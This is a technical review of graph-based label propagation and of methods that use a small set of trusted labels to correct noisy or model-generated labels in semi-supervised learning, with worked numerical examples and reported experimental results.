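Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, hold the seeds at their human labels and choose the remaining values f to minimise

E(f) = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

which penalises similar items for having different values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the averaging rule for each unlabelled node j:

f_j = Σ w_ij f_i / Σ w_ij, summed over the neighbours i

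On a connected graph this has exactly one solution, which can be described using a random walk. The walk starts at an unlabelled photograph j, follows edges at random in proportion to their weights, and stops at the first seed it reaches. The value f_j is the probability that the walk stops at a cat minus the probability that it stops at a fox.

Label propagation has a unique solution, so a mistake partway through the calculation does not affect the result, whereas in self-training with hard labels, an early wrong label can change the final model. Errors in label propagation come only from the graph and the seed labels, but hard clamping makes errors in the seed labels permanent.

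### Soft clamping

Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, let the seeds move as well. Their update, usually called label spreading, is

F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1−α)Y

Y holds the original labels, with zeros for unlabelled items, and F(t) holds the values after t steps. S is the matrix of edge weights, with each weight divided by the square roots of the total edge weight at its two ends. At every step a node takes a share α from its neighbours and 1−α from its original label. The values converge to

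F* = (1−α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y

where I is the identity matrix. The same F* minimises a cost with two terms:

Q(F) = Σ w_ij (F_i/√D_i − F_j/√D_j)² + μ Σ (F_i − Y_i)²

The first sum rewards agreement between neighbours, and the second rewards agreement with the original labels. The first sum counts each edge once, and D_i is the total edge weight at node i. The two versions match when α = 1/(1+μ), so α = 0.5 corresponds to μ = 1 and α = 0.9 to μ = 0.11.

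Zhou and colleagues fixed α at 0.99 and gave the competing methods their best settings, because they knew of no reliable way to choose settings with very few labels. At 0.99, a seed's own human label has only 1% of the weight in each of the seed's updates. The human labels are still the only source of information about classes, because everything else in Y is zero. With a high α, a seed loses its label if conflicting labels spreading through the graph from other seeds are strong enough to outweigh it.

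The parameter α also controls how far labels spread, because a label's influence is multiplied by α at each step along the graph. After ten steps, 90% of that influence remains at α = 0.99, 35% at α = 0.9 and almost none at α = 0.1. Lowering α to protect the seeds therefore also limits how far their labels spread.

One reason to let the seeds' values change is that annotators make mistakes. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, give another reason, which applies even when every label is right. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat may lie in a region made up mostly of foxes, and holding it at +1 would then push the scores of the fox photographs around it towards "cat".

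### Four photographs

In a graph of four photographs, every pair is joined by an edge of weight 1. Two photographs have the human label "cat" (+1), one has "fox" (−1) and one has no label. Hard clamping keeps the human labels fixed and gives the unlabelled photograph the average of those labels, (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so it is classified as "cat".

Under soft clamping, a photograph whose original label is y ends at

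0.25 + (y − 0.25)(1−α)/(1+α/3)

where 0.25 is the average of the four original labels, 1, 1, −1 and 0. For the fox seed this is 0.25 − 1.25(1−α)/(1+α/3), which passes zero at α = 0.75.

| Treatment | "Cat" seeds | "Fox" seed | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clamping | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.33 |
| α = 0.5 | +0.57 | −0.29 | +0.14 |
| α = 0.75 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| α = 0.9 | +0.31 | +0.15 | +0.23 |
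| α = 0.99 | +0.26 | +0.24 | +0.25 |

At α = 0.75, the fox seed's neighbours average 1/3. They contribute 0.75 × 1/3 = +0.25 to the seed's score, and its own label contributes −0.25, so the two cancel. Above 0.75, the seed's label changes to cat. The calculation is the same whether the annotator misclicked or the photograph shows a real fox that looks like a cat.

The threshold rises with the number of unlabelled items around the seeds. In a group of n mutually connected items whose seed labels add up to s (here 2 − 1 = 1), the lone dissenting seed changes sign once α exceeds (n−1)/(n−1+s). With the same three seeds, that is 0.94 in a group of 16 and 0.99 in a group of 100. This happens because the second sum in the cost function, as Bengio and colleagues point out, includes the unlabelled items and pulls them towards their "original label" of zero. Each unlabelled item therefore weakens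 the majority's evidence against the dissenting seed.

### Dongle nodes

The hard-clamping paper already contains a more flexible way to soften a seed. Zhu and colleagues wanted to combine the graph with a classifier trained on the seeds alone. They attach to each unlabelled node an extra node, a "dongle", which holds the classifier's prediction h. If the dongle supplies a share η of the average, the node's value becomes

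(1−η) · (average of its neighbours) + η · h

If a classifier labels the unlabelled photograph above "fox", then h = −1 and the photograph's value is (1−η)/3 − η. When η exceeds 0.25, this value is negative and the final label is "fox".

They add that if the human labels may be wrong, one could attach dongles to the seeds too and move the labels onto them. The label on the dongle then stays fixed, while the seed's own label can change. A very strong dongle edge reproduces hard clamping, and with a weak one the seed's label depends mostly on its neighbours.

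In the four-photograph example, if each of the three seeds has a dongle edge of weight v, the fox seed changes sign when v falls below 4/3. Its human label then supplies less than 31% of its average. In a group of 100 with the same three seeds, this threshold is 25%, whereas under label spreading it was 1%. Dongles on the seeds do not pull on the unlabelled items, so adding more unlabelled items does little to stop a wrong seed from changing sign.

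Each dongle's edge can also have its own strength. A label that two experts have checked might get a strong edge, a hurried annotator's label a weaker one, and a model's self-label the weakest. If a seed's edge is r times as strong as a self-label's, r corresponds to the per-label ratio in the training loss.

### How error grows with distance from the seeds

*Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper bound on the error of label propagation when every unlabelled item also has a prior guess, such as a classifier's prediction, attached with strength v. The paper keeps the seeds hard-clamped and assumes they are correct.

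The proof sorts items into rings by the number of steps to the nearest seed. Ring k contains n_k items, and the prior's average error there is e_k. C_in(k) is the total weight of edges leading back towards the seeds, and C_out(k) is the total weight leading further out. Finally, s_k is the weight of edges that join a ring-k item to an item of another class, so a small s_k means that the graph is smooth there. Two quantities matter for each ring:

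c_k = (s_k + v·n_k·e_k) / (C_in(k) + v·n_k)

γ_k = C_out(k) / (C_in(k) + v·n_k)

The average error in ring k is then at most a constant times d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k, where

d_k = c_k + γ_k·c_(k+1) + γ_k·γ_(k+1)·c_(k+2) + …, up to the last ring

The sum gains a term with every step away from the seeds, so the guarantee weakens with distance. The products of γ measure how much problems in outer rings affect the rings further in. The effect of distant rings soon becomes negligible when more edge weight leads inwards than outwards, which puts γ below 1, but it can grow exponentially when more leads outwards.

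Suppose a ring has 100 items, 300 edges inwards and 400 outwards, and 30 edges that cross between classes. Without a prior, c is 0.10 and γ is 1.33. With v = 3, a prior that is wrong on 10% of the items leaves c at 0.10 and lowers γ to 0.67, which improves the guarantee. A prior that is wrong on 30% also lowers γ to 0.67 but doubles c to 0.20. Pukdee and colleagues recommend giving the prior more weight when its error is about as low as the graph's own mismatch, s_k/C_in(k). A clearly worse prior may still help in parts of the graph that have few edges connecting them to the seeds.

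The theorem is more useful for understanding these trade-offs than for setting v, because it leaves the constant unspecified, assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly within each ring, and would require estimating s_k and e_k from labelled data. In a self-training loop, the prior would be the model's self-labels, which are probably also least accurate far from the seeds, where the prior is most needed.

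The experiments used 100 seeds and a set of handwritten rules that label some items and abstain on others. Label propagation alone reached 12% of the training items for YouTube comments, 9% for text messages and under 2% for biomedical text. Attaching the rules as dongles, weighted by estimated accuracy, raised these shares to 90%, 49% and 92%. On the YouTube comments, a classifier trained on the resulting labels scored 90.3%, compared with 82.0% using propagation alone and 87.4% using the rules and seeds without the graph. On the other datasets, adding the graph to the rules and seeds improved the score by about a point or less. The appendix considers edge weights based on the log-odds of each labeller's accuracy.

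### Does soft clamping rescue wrong seeds?

De Aquino Afonso and Berton (2020), in *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning*, deliberately flipped some seed labels and compared the two kinds of clamping. Digit1, one of their datasets, has 1,500 artificial images of the digit 1 in two classes, which depend on the tilt of the digit. These are the average accuracies over 20 random draws:

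| Seeds | Share flipped | Hard clamping | Soft, α = 0.9 | Soft, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | none | 96.6% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| 150 | 20% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 81.4% |
| 15 | none | 86.9% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| 15 | 20% | 74.3% | 79.6% | 71.6% |

With 150 seeds, letting their labels change brought no benefit. With 15 seeds, soft clamping at α = 0.9 did better than hard clamping, but most of that lead was present even when every label was correct. With 75 seeds and 20% of their labels flipped, hard clamping scored 90.9% and soft clamping 88.5%. Pal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Label Propagation with Neural Networks*, say that clamping performs poorly when the initial labels are noisy, but these results give little reason to expect soft clamping to do better.

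The poor scores at α = 0.1 suggest why. Of the soft versions, this one gives each seed's label the most weight, but it also keeps the label's influence close to the seed, where there are few other seeds to outweigh a wrong label. Hard clamping doesn't limit the distance in this way, so many seeds can influence an unlabelled image, and the correct ones usually outweigh the rest. How far the labels spread probably matters more here than whether a seed's label can be corrected.

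*Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter* (de Aquino Afonso and Berton, 2020), a second paper by the same researchers, tests whether the seeds themselves get corrected. It uses ISOLET, a collection of 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, with 1,040 seeds. With 20% of the seeds flipped, soft clamping gave the right label to 80.8% of the seeds, so nearly all the flipped seeds kept their wrong labels. With 40% flipped, the figure was 60.2%. This is less surprising given the threshold calculated above, since α = 0.9 would leave a wrong seed uncorrected in a group of 16 with a net majority of one seed.

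### Leaving each seed out in turn

Their remedy is to ask what label each seed would get if it had none of its own. In label spreading this needs no retraining. The matrix (I − αS)⁻¹ lists how much every seed influences every item, so setting its diagonal to zero removes each seed's influence on itself. The filter works as follows:

1. Predict each seed's class from the other seeds alone, and scale the scores to add up to one.
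2. Find the seed whose human label gets the lowest probability.
3. Remove that seed, subtract its influence on the others, and repeat.

In the four-photograph example, the fox seed's label gets a probability of 0 from the other seeds, which are both cats. Each cat seed's label gets 0.5, because the other seeds are one cat and one fox. The filter removes the fox seed at any α between 0 and 1, whereas soft clamping overrides its label only when α is above 0.75. After the fox seed is removed, the labels of the two cat seeds agree completely.

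On ISOLET, filtering and relabelling raised the share of correctly labelled seeds from 80.8% to 94.0% when 20% of the seeds were flipped, and from 40.0% to 78.5% when 60% were flipped. Accuracy on the other recordings rose much less, from 82.9% to 83.1% in the 20% case and from 70.7% to 74.4% in the 60% case. These are best-case figures, because the experimenters gave the filter the number of wrong seeds.

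In a harder test, they flipped the labels of 30 of 150 seeds on three smaller datasets. With 80% of its removals correct, the filter found 88.5% of the wrong seeds on Digit1, 72.3% on a set of handwritten digits and 48.5% on COIL2, a set of photographed objects. The other 20% of its removals discarded good human labels. De Aquino Afonso and Berton warn that removing too many seeds can do more damage than removing too few, and suggest using a strict cut-off or rechecking the suspect seeds.

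These tests used random flips, which are easy to catch because a wrong seed usually has correct ones nearby. The filter would miss systematic errors because the wrong seeds would agree with one another.

### Giving each seed its own trust

Graph neural networks, which compute a prediction for each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, have the same weakness. *Towards Robust Adaptation of Graph Foundation Models under Label Noise* (2026) notes that combining features this way can spread a wrong label and make its effects worse.

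Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction*, respond by softening each seed separately. They score a seed by how much influence reaches it from seeds of other classes, through both the graph's links and similarity of features. A statistical model then sorts the scores into a low group and a high group and gives each seed a probability β of belonging to the low one, which they treat as the probability that its label is right. The seed's training label becomes

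β · (human label) + (1−β) · (prediction from its neighbours)

A seed's label hardly changes at β = 0.95, but at β = 0.2 it comes mostly from the network's predictions for neighboring items.

With 20% of the labels replaced at random, accuracy on Cora, a standard graph of linked research papers, was 80.9%, compared with 70.3% for a plain graph network. The gain ranged from 3 to almost 11 points across six datasets. An earlier method that adds links between similar items reached 80.0% on Cora, so much of the gain does not depend on this score. Because the replacement labels come from the network being trained, the second term can reintroduce confirmation bias. Keeping part of the human label reduces this risk but does not remove it.

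### Spreading single annotations

In *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) try to estimate what share of annotators would choose each class. They start from individual annotations, which may disagree, whereas the methods so far start from one label per seed. They spread each annotation separately with Zhou and colleagues' formula, then estimate an image's label as the average of all the annotations, weighted by how strongly each one reaches the image. If "cat" annotations reach a blurred photograph with three times the total weight of "fox" annotations, the estimate is 0.75 cat and 0.25 fox. A small total weight across all classes signals that the estimate is uncertain.

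They prove that the estimates become accurate as the collection grows, even if the number of annotations per image shrinks towards zero, provided that nearby images have similar label distributions. This guarantee gives little practical help in many dimensions. Their experiments describe each image by 20 numbers, and in 20 dimensions the required number of annotations per image starts to fall only beyond about 10¹⁸ images, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

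From a set of 10,000 photographs with about 50 human annotations each, they drew 1,000 annotations and measured the typical error in the estimated probabilities. The error was 0.124 at α = 0.5, 0.110 at α = 0.9 and 0.113 at α = 0.99. CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text, had an error of 0.111 without any of these annotations, so the human labels added almost nothing here. On handwritten characters, CLIP's error was 0.289, and spreading reduced it to 0.054.

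The best α fell as the number of annotations per image rose. For a benchmark of ten datasets, Klees and colleagues set α to 0.9 with one annotation for every ten images, 0.75 with one per image and 0.1 with ten per image. Once an image has many annotations of its own, its neighbours' labels add less information and are more likely to introduce errors. Nigam and colleagues found the same pattern when they weighted unlabelled documents.

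### Where the graph fails

A region without seeds gets no useful label. If nothing connects it to a seed, label spreading leaves its values at zero and hard clamping has no unique answer there. COIL2 has photographs of 24 objects, and the photographs of one object tend to form their own cluster. With 15 seeds, at least nine objects have none, and hard clamping was 64.6% accurate, compared with 87.1% with 150 seeds. More seeds or outside predictions could fix this, but changing α could not, since no human label was available to spread.

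The other danger is that the graph reflects the wrong distinction. If photographs count as similar because they share a snowy background, labels will spread from cats in snow to foxes in snow. Zhu and colleagues warn against fully trusting the graph, and suggest adjusting the results to match the expected proportions of the classes. This can correct the number of fox labels but still leave them on the wrong images. Building knowledge into the similarity measure can help more. With 30 labelled images, Zhou and colleagues cut their error on handwritten digits to about 1% by making the measure allow for shifts of one pixel.

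De Aquino Afonso and Berton tested misleading clusters using artificial data in which each class forms two clouds of points, and each cloud overlaps more with a cloud of the other class than with the other cloud of its own class. With 15 correct seeds, hard clamping scored 51.7%, about chance. It did no better on a companion dataset whose two clouds matched the classes, so misleading clusters don't fully explain the low score. Both datasets have 241 dimensions, where a point's nearest neighbours may be a poor guide to its class. A method that fits the seeds using only the broadest patterns in the graph scored 79.7% and 71.9% on the two datasets, so the graphs contained information that averaging between neighbours did not capture.

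Pal and Chakrabarti found that accuracy on a graph of Flickr users rose during the first steps of label spreading and then fell, which they attribute to accumulating errors. More steps could not have reversed the fall, because the final values depend on the seeds and the graph, not the starting point, and those values were less accurate than the ones from an early stop. The decline stopped when they trained a classifier alongside the spreading and moved each method's predictions towards the other's. On the Pubmed graph of medical papers, the combined method scored 0.85, against 0.63 for spreading and 0.43 for a classifier that used only the papers' features. But the spreading baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Pal and Chakrabarti report setting μ to 0.99 on Zhou and colleagues' advice, but that advice was about α, and μ = 0.99 corresponds to an α of about 0.5.

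## Using trusted labels to judge the model's labels

The leave-one-out filter checks each seed against the other seeds, but seeds can also check self-labels. If a human and the model have both labelled the same 100 photographs, their disagreements indicate how far to trust the model on the 10,000 photographs that only it has labelled. Seeds used this way can affect thousands of other labels, even when they make up only 1% of the training examples. Unlike a confidence threshold, they also provide a check from outside the model.

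Much of the relevant research concerns "noisy" labels from any source, such as categories scraped from shopping sites. Experimenters, including de Aquino Afonso and Berton, often corrupt correct labels at random. A model's own mistakes are less random, so these results are probably too optimistic for self-training.

### Estimating which classes get confused

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use seeds to estimate how often the untrusted labels confuse one class with another. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, has three steps:

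1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels alone, so that it learns to predict which label an item would receive, right or wrong.
2. Run it on the seeds. For each true class i, average its output probabilities over the seeds of that class. The averages form row i of a matrix C, in which C_ij estimates the chance that an item of class i gets the label j.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data. Seeds get the ordinary loss. For every other item, convert the classifier's probabilities p into predicted label probabilities q, and compare q with the untrusted label:

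q_j = Σ p_i · C_ij, summed over the true classes i

Suppose the seeds give this matrix:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fox | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the new classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of being a fox, the predicted probability of the label "cat" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. When the untrusted label is "cat", the loss is 0.80, compared with 2.30 without the correction.

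If 40% of a group of near-identical foxes are labelled "cat", ordinary training settles at a 0.4 probability of "cat". Corrected training settles at zero, because the matrix already gives foxes a 40% chance of that label. Even if 70% of the foxes were labelled "cat", corrected training would still settle on "fox", as long as the matrix showed that rate. The correction fails when the matrix's two rows are equal, for example when every cat and every fox is labelled "cat", because the label then contains no information about the animal.

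Step 2 averages probabilities because counting top predictions would be misleading. If 40% of similar foxes are labelled "cat", the classifier gives each one a probability of about 0.4 for "cat". Its top prediction is then always "fox", so a count would show no confusion. Averaging also needs few seeds. If every fox gets about 0.4 for "cat", a single fox seed is enough to fill in the row.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 trusted labels, switching the remaining labels to another class at rates from 0 to 100%. The average error across these rates was 53.3% without correction, 39.6% with the trusted labels alone and 6.6% with the correction. When they replaced the true labels with random ones instead, the errors were 31.9%, 39.6% and 9.0%, respectively.

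Another of their experiments is closer to self-training. They trained a network for only ten epochs and drew labels at random from its flattened output probabilities, so that 40% of the labels were correct. These were the errors of classifiers trained on the result:

| Seeds | Seeds only | All labels, no correction | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.9% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| 2,500 | 39.6% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
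| 5,000 | 31.3% | 25.9% | 19.2% |

With 500 seeds, the correction adds little. Training without it on labels that are 40% accurate already produces a classifier that is 72% accurate, probably because drawing labels at random scatters the errors. A loop that keeps the model's top predictions would not have this advantage.

### Weighting each label by its effect on the seeds

A confusion matrix treats all labels of a class alike. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, give every example its own weight, which they recompute at each training step. They estimate how a small step on example i would change the loss on the seeds. To a first approximation, the seed loss falls if the example's gradient g_i points in a similar direction to the seeds' average gradient g_seed. The weights are

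u_i = max(g_i · g_seed, 0)

w_i = u_i / Σ u_j, summed over the examples j in the batch

The model then trains on the batch with these weights. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

In the earlier table, the pushes on "cat", "fox" and "dog" for a seed labelled "fox" were −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. A similar photograph with the self-label "fox" has the same pushes, and multiplying the two sets term by term and adding the products gives 0.86. With the self-label "cat", the photograph's pushes are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and the sum is −0.44, so the weight is zero. In the network's last layer, the sum is multiplied by the similarity of the two photographs' features, so a correct self-label on a photograph unlike any seed may get almost no weight.

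*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a function V, a small neural network with one hidden layer that converts an example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. In each training iteration, the classifier takes a trial step with the current weights, the method updates V's parameters to reduce the seed loss after that trial step, and the classifier then takes its real step with the new weights. V rises at loss levels where the examples' gradients tend to agree with the seeds' gradients. When the researchers corrupted labels at random, V learnt to give less weight to examples with a high loss.

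This could work badly on hard self-labels. A self-label with 0.95 confidence has a loss of 0.05 whether it is right or wrong, so V gives both the same weight. We can then use the seeds to estimate how reliable such labels are on average, but not to tell which ones to reject.

Shu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 clean images. The last row uses a smaller network than the other two:

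| Corrupted labels | No correction | Ren and colleagues | Gold Loss Correction | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 78.8% |
| 60%, to random classes | 30.9% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 58.8% |
| 40%, to similar classes | 43.0% | 51.0% | 62.2% | 58.6% |

The matrix did best when labels moved to a few similar classes, which is the pattern it describes. All three methods lowered accuracy by one to seven points when the labels were already correct.

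The rankings are less certain than they appear in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested Ren and colleagues' method on CIFAR-100 and measured an average error of 70.0%, compared with 54.4% with no correction and 30.2% with their own method. Both comparisons come from the inventors of a competing method.

Ren and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much the seeds contribute. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, learned weights gave 86.9% accuracy, random weights, which used no clean images, gave 86.1%, and equal weights gave 68.0%. Most of the gain came from making it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. The seeds mattered more when the 40% of changed labels all moved to a single class. Random weights then gave 69.5%, and learned weights with ten clean images per class gave 86.7%. However, stopping ordinary training early and fine-tuning on the same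 100 images gave 85.2%.

### Training the labeller on its student's results

Reweighting can silence a wrong self-label but cannot replace it. In Pham, Dai and colleagues' *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), the seeds help to change the model that produces the labels. A teacher network labels unlabelled images and a student network learns from them. Each round of updates works as follows:

1. The teacher draws a label ŷ for an unlabelled image from its output probabilities.
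2. The student takes one training step on that label.
3. The researchers compute the student's gradient on a batch of seeds after the step, and compare it with the gradient of the step itself:

h = η · (gradient on the seeds) · (gradient on the self-label)

4. The teacher takes a training step towards ŷ, multiplied by h.

η is the student's learning rate. The teacher becomes more likely to give that label if the step reduced the seed loss (h is positive), and less likely if the step increased it (h is negative). For example, a teacher that gives a fox a 0.6 probability of being a cat will lower that probability if learning "cat" makes the student worse on fox seeds. In practice, Pham and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, because the raw product ranged from about −50,000 to 50,000. They also train the teacher directly on the seeds and with another semi-supervised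 method.

With 4,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, the student reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for that other method alone and 95.7% for FixMatch. With a tenth of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9%.

The evidence that feedback reduces confirmation bias is more limited. Pham and colleagues tested it on a toy problem with 2,000 points in two crescents and six labeled points. In a typical run, ordinary self-training misclassified half the points, including some of the labeled ones, while Meta Pseudo Labels separated the crescents. They report that Meta Pseudo Labels had a much higher success rate over several runs, but give no figure.

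The researchers plotted how often the student agreed with the teacher's labels during training on CIFAR-10. Agreement was much lower than a supervised network's accuracy on its own training labels. They argue that this disagreement keeps the teacher changing and prevents it from settling on early mistakes. The curves fit that explanation, but they do not show how many wrong self-labels the teacher corrected or how confident it was in the rest. When the researchers added feedback to a teacher trained by ordinary pseudo-labelling, accuracy rose only from 83.8% to 84.1%. It rose from 85.5% to 87.6% when they added feedback to a teacher trained on heavily distorted images.

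### Subtracting the model's error

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, use the seeds to cancel the bias of the self-labels in the loss. The model labels every item, including the seeds, and the loss is

L = (mean self-label loss on all items) − (mean self-label loss on the seeds) + (mean human-label loss on the seeds)

If the self-labels are perfect, the last two terms are identical and cancel, so the model trains on all 10,100 photographs as though humans had labelled them. If the self-labels are useless, the first two terms still measure the same quantity, one on all the photographs and the other on a random sample of them. With enough data they cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on the seeds.

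The same formula can estimate the share of foxes. Suppose the model labels 42% of all the photographs and 40% of the seeds "fox", while humans label 48% of the seeds "fox". The estimate is 0.42 − 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.50. This is the prediction-powered estimator from statistics. It removes the bias b, which the best trust weight depended on, and doesn't require choosing a weight.

However, the correction has a random error of its own. If the true share is one half and the model's mistakes fall equally on both classes, 100 seeds and 10,000 self-labels together give the following precision:

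| Share of photographs on which model and humans disagree | Number of seeds that would be as precise alone |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 480 |
| 20% | about 125 |
| 50% | about 50 |

At 50% disagreement, the model's labels are no better than guesses, and using them is worse than ignoring them. Multiplying the two self-label terms by a coefficient can reduce this harm, since setting it to zero leaves only the seeds. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) develops a way to tune this kind of coefficient during training.

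Zhu, Ding and colleagues found that minimising the loss directly could make training unstable. The minus sign is a likely cause. On a seed that a human labels "fox" and the model labels "cat", the last two terms reduce to the raw score for "cat" minus the raw score for "fox", which training can push down without limit. They fix this by multiplying the two terms by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over training. This schedule starts with the self-labels and gradually adds the human correction, whereas Lee's gradually added the self-labels.

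On 100 classes from ImageNet, the method beat an ordinary mixture of human labels and self-labels by 5.5 percentage points when 20% of the images had human labels. On a smaller version with 100 images per class, its accuracy was 2.75% with one human label per class, against 2.73% for the ordinary mixture. With five labels per class it was 4.9% against 4.3%, and with twenty it was 13.5% against 13.9%. In detecting objects around a car, the method helped when a sixteenth of the labels were used, but with a quarter of them it did slightly worse than the ordinary mixture.

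### Choosing from a short list

The methods so far use seeds to estimate quantities, such as a matrix, a weight or a bias. Seeds can do more when the untrusted data have already narrowed the answer to a few candidates. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, assume that a fraction α of the data comes from the true source and that the rest could be anything, including examples an adversary chose. If α is one half, the false data might be a shifted copy of the true data, and no method could identify the real half.

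Even when most of the data are false, an algorithm may still be able to produce a short list of answers that contains at least one good one. Charikar and colleagues prove this for a range of problems, including estimating an average in many dimensions. The algorithm can then use a few verified examples to pick an answer from the list. They call this combination the *semi-verified* model, and the number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers on the list.

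For example, suppose a wrong candidate has at most an even chance of fitting each verified example. With 20 candidates, the chance that any wrong one fits 12 examples in a row is at most 19/4,096, or about 0.5%. With 1,000 candidates, 18 examples give a similar bound. Some training methods for language models similarly use a few verified answers to decide which answers to trust among those the model chose by voting among its own outputs.

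The chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, which led to large errors even after verification. The paper studies how to produce more accurate lists and describes the best achievable error rate for semi-verified learning as an open question.

Self-training may also break the theory's central assumption that some of the untrusted data is a fair sample from the true source. If the model has labelled every fox "cat", the correctly self-labelled examples include no foxes, so the list may not include a good answer. Choosing from the list with the seeds would then give the least bad candidate.

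### Overfitting a small seed set

Lee's network fitted all its seeds. If such a network supplied the self-labels for the doubly robust loss, its labels on the seeds would match the human ones exactly. The correction would then be zero, and every self-label would count as correct. Zhu, Ding and colleagues recommend splitting the seeds, using some to train the labeller and the rest to compute the correction. This restores the guarantee but leaves fewer seeds for each job.

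Using seeds only to choose weights makes overfitting less likely than training on them directly. In the test where all changed labels moved to one class, the accuracy of Ren and colleagues' method fell by about two percentage points with only 15 clean images, and did not improve with more than 100. Fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images and caught up at around 1,000. Shu and colleagues reduce the risk further by learning one simple weighting function instead of thousands of separate weights. In Meta Pseudo Labels, the teacher trains on the seeds, but the student does not until a final fine-tuning stage.

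These precautions are not guaranteed to work. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that existing convergence proofs for reweighting do not rule out overfitting to wrong labels. It finds that the weights of wrongly labelled examples fall during an early stage of training, but says the effect of the seeds' quality and bias is not yet fully understood.

A confusion matrix can also be unreliable when trusted labels are scarce. On photographs of house numbers with random label errors, Hendrycks and colleagues' correction gave an average error of 28.1% with 1% of the labels trusted, worse than the 25.5% without correction. With 5% trusted, the error fell to 2.8%. Until recently, there was no theory of how accurate such a matrix would be for a given amount of data. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026)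 proves error bounds for a new estimator.

### Errors that depend on the input

Gold Loss Correction assumes that every fox has the same chance of being labelled "cat". Suppose instead that 40% of the foxes are in snow and the model labels all of those "cat", while it labels every other fox correctly. The seeds give the same matrix as before. But for a fox in snow, which is always labelled "cat", the corrected loss −log(0.4 + 0.5p) is lowest when p, the probability of "cat", is 1, so the correction leaves these foxes mislabelled.

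We should expect this kind of error from a model that keeps its top predictions, and errors in real collections may resemble it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their method on a million clothing images with labels from online shops, using about 50,000 human labels. Accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 79.0% for a similar correction whose matrix did not use the human labels. The gain was much smaller than in the experiments with switched labels.

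One solution is to let the matrix vary from item to item. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) describes work that estimates separate matrices for parts of an input and combines them into one for each item. This fits the problem better but requires estimating more numbers. Ren and colleagues' weights already depend on an image's features, so a seed showing a fox in snow can reduce the weight of wrong labels on similar photographs.

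The doubly robust loss does not require errors to depend only on the class. If foxes in snow are as common among the seeds as in the rest of the data, the subtraction cancels the effect of the wrong labels on average. With 100 seeds there may be few such foxes, so the correction will be noisy. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) extends the loss to use contextual information, which earlier versions ignore.

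Some recent methods estimate the matrix without any seeds. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) builds it from examples that an algorithm identifies as probably clean. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) applies a matrix to the quality scores that language models give training examples, and estimates it from how often the scores of similar examples agree. Like the leave-one-out filter, this comparison would probably miss mistakes that similar examples share.

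### Seeds drawn from easier cases

People often label what is easy to label. Suppose 90 of the 100 seeds are photographs taken in daylight and 10 were taken at night, but half of the whole collection was taken at night. If the model is wrong on 4% of daylight photographs and 40% of night ones, its error rate will be about 7.6% on the seeds but 22% on the whole collection. Every method that judges self-labels by their average performance on the seeds will overestimate the model's accuracy here.

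Zhu, Ding and colleagues correct for this by weighting each seed by its kind's share of the unlabelled data divided by its kind's share of the seeds. Each daylight seed then counts 0.56 times and each night seed five times, which brings the expected estimate back to 22%. The weighted estimate is less precise, because the weighted seeds are worth only about 36 evenly weighted ones. The resulting loss is right on average if either these weights or the self-labels are accurate. Weighting cannot help if there are no night seeds at all. A similar gap arises when human overseers can check only the easier answers of a stronger model.

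The mix of classes can also differ. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (Pham, Herrmann and Zabih, 2025) first estimates how common each class is in the unlabelled data, then uses the estimate to improve the self-labels. This improved several common forms of pseudo-labelling. Meta-Weight-Net avoids the problem by assuming that the clean seeds are balanced across classes. *CMW-Net* (2022), a class-aware successor, states this requirement explicitly.

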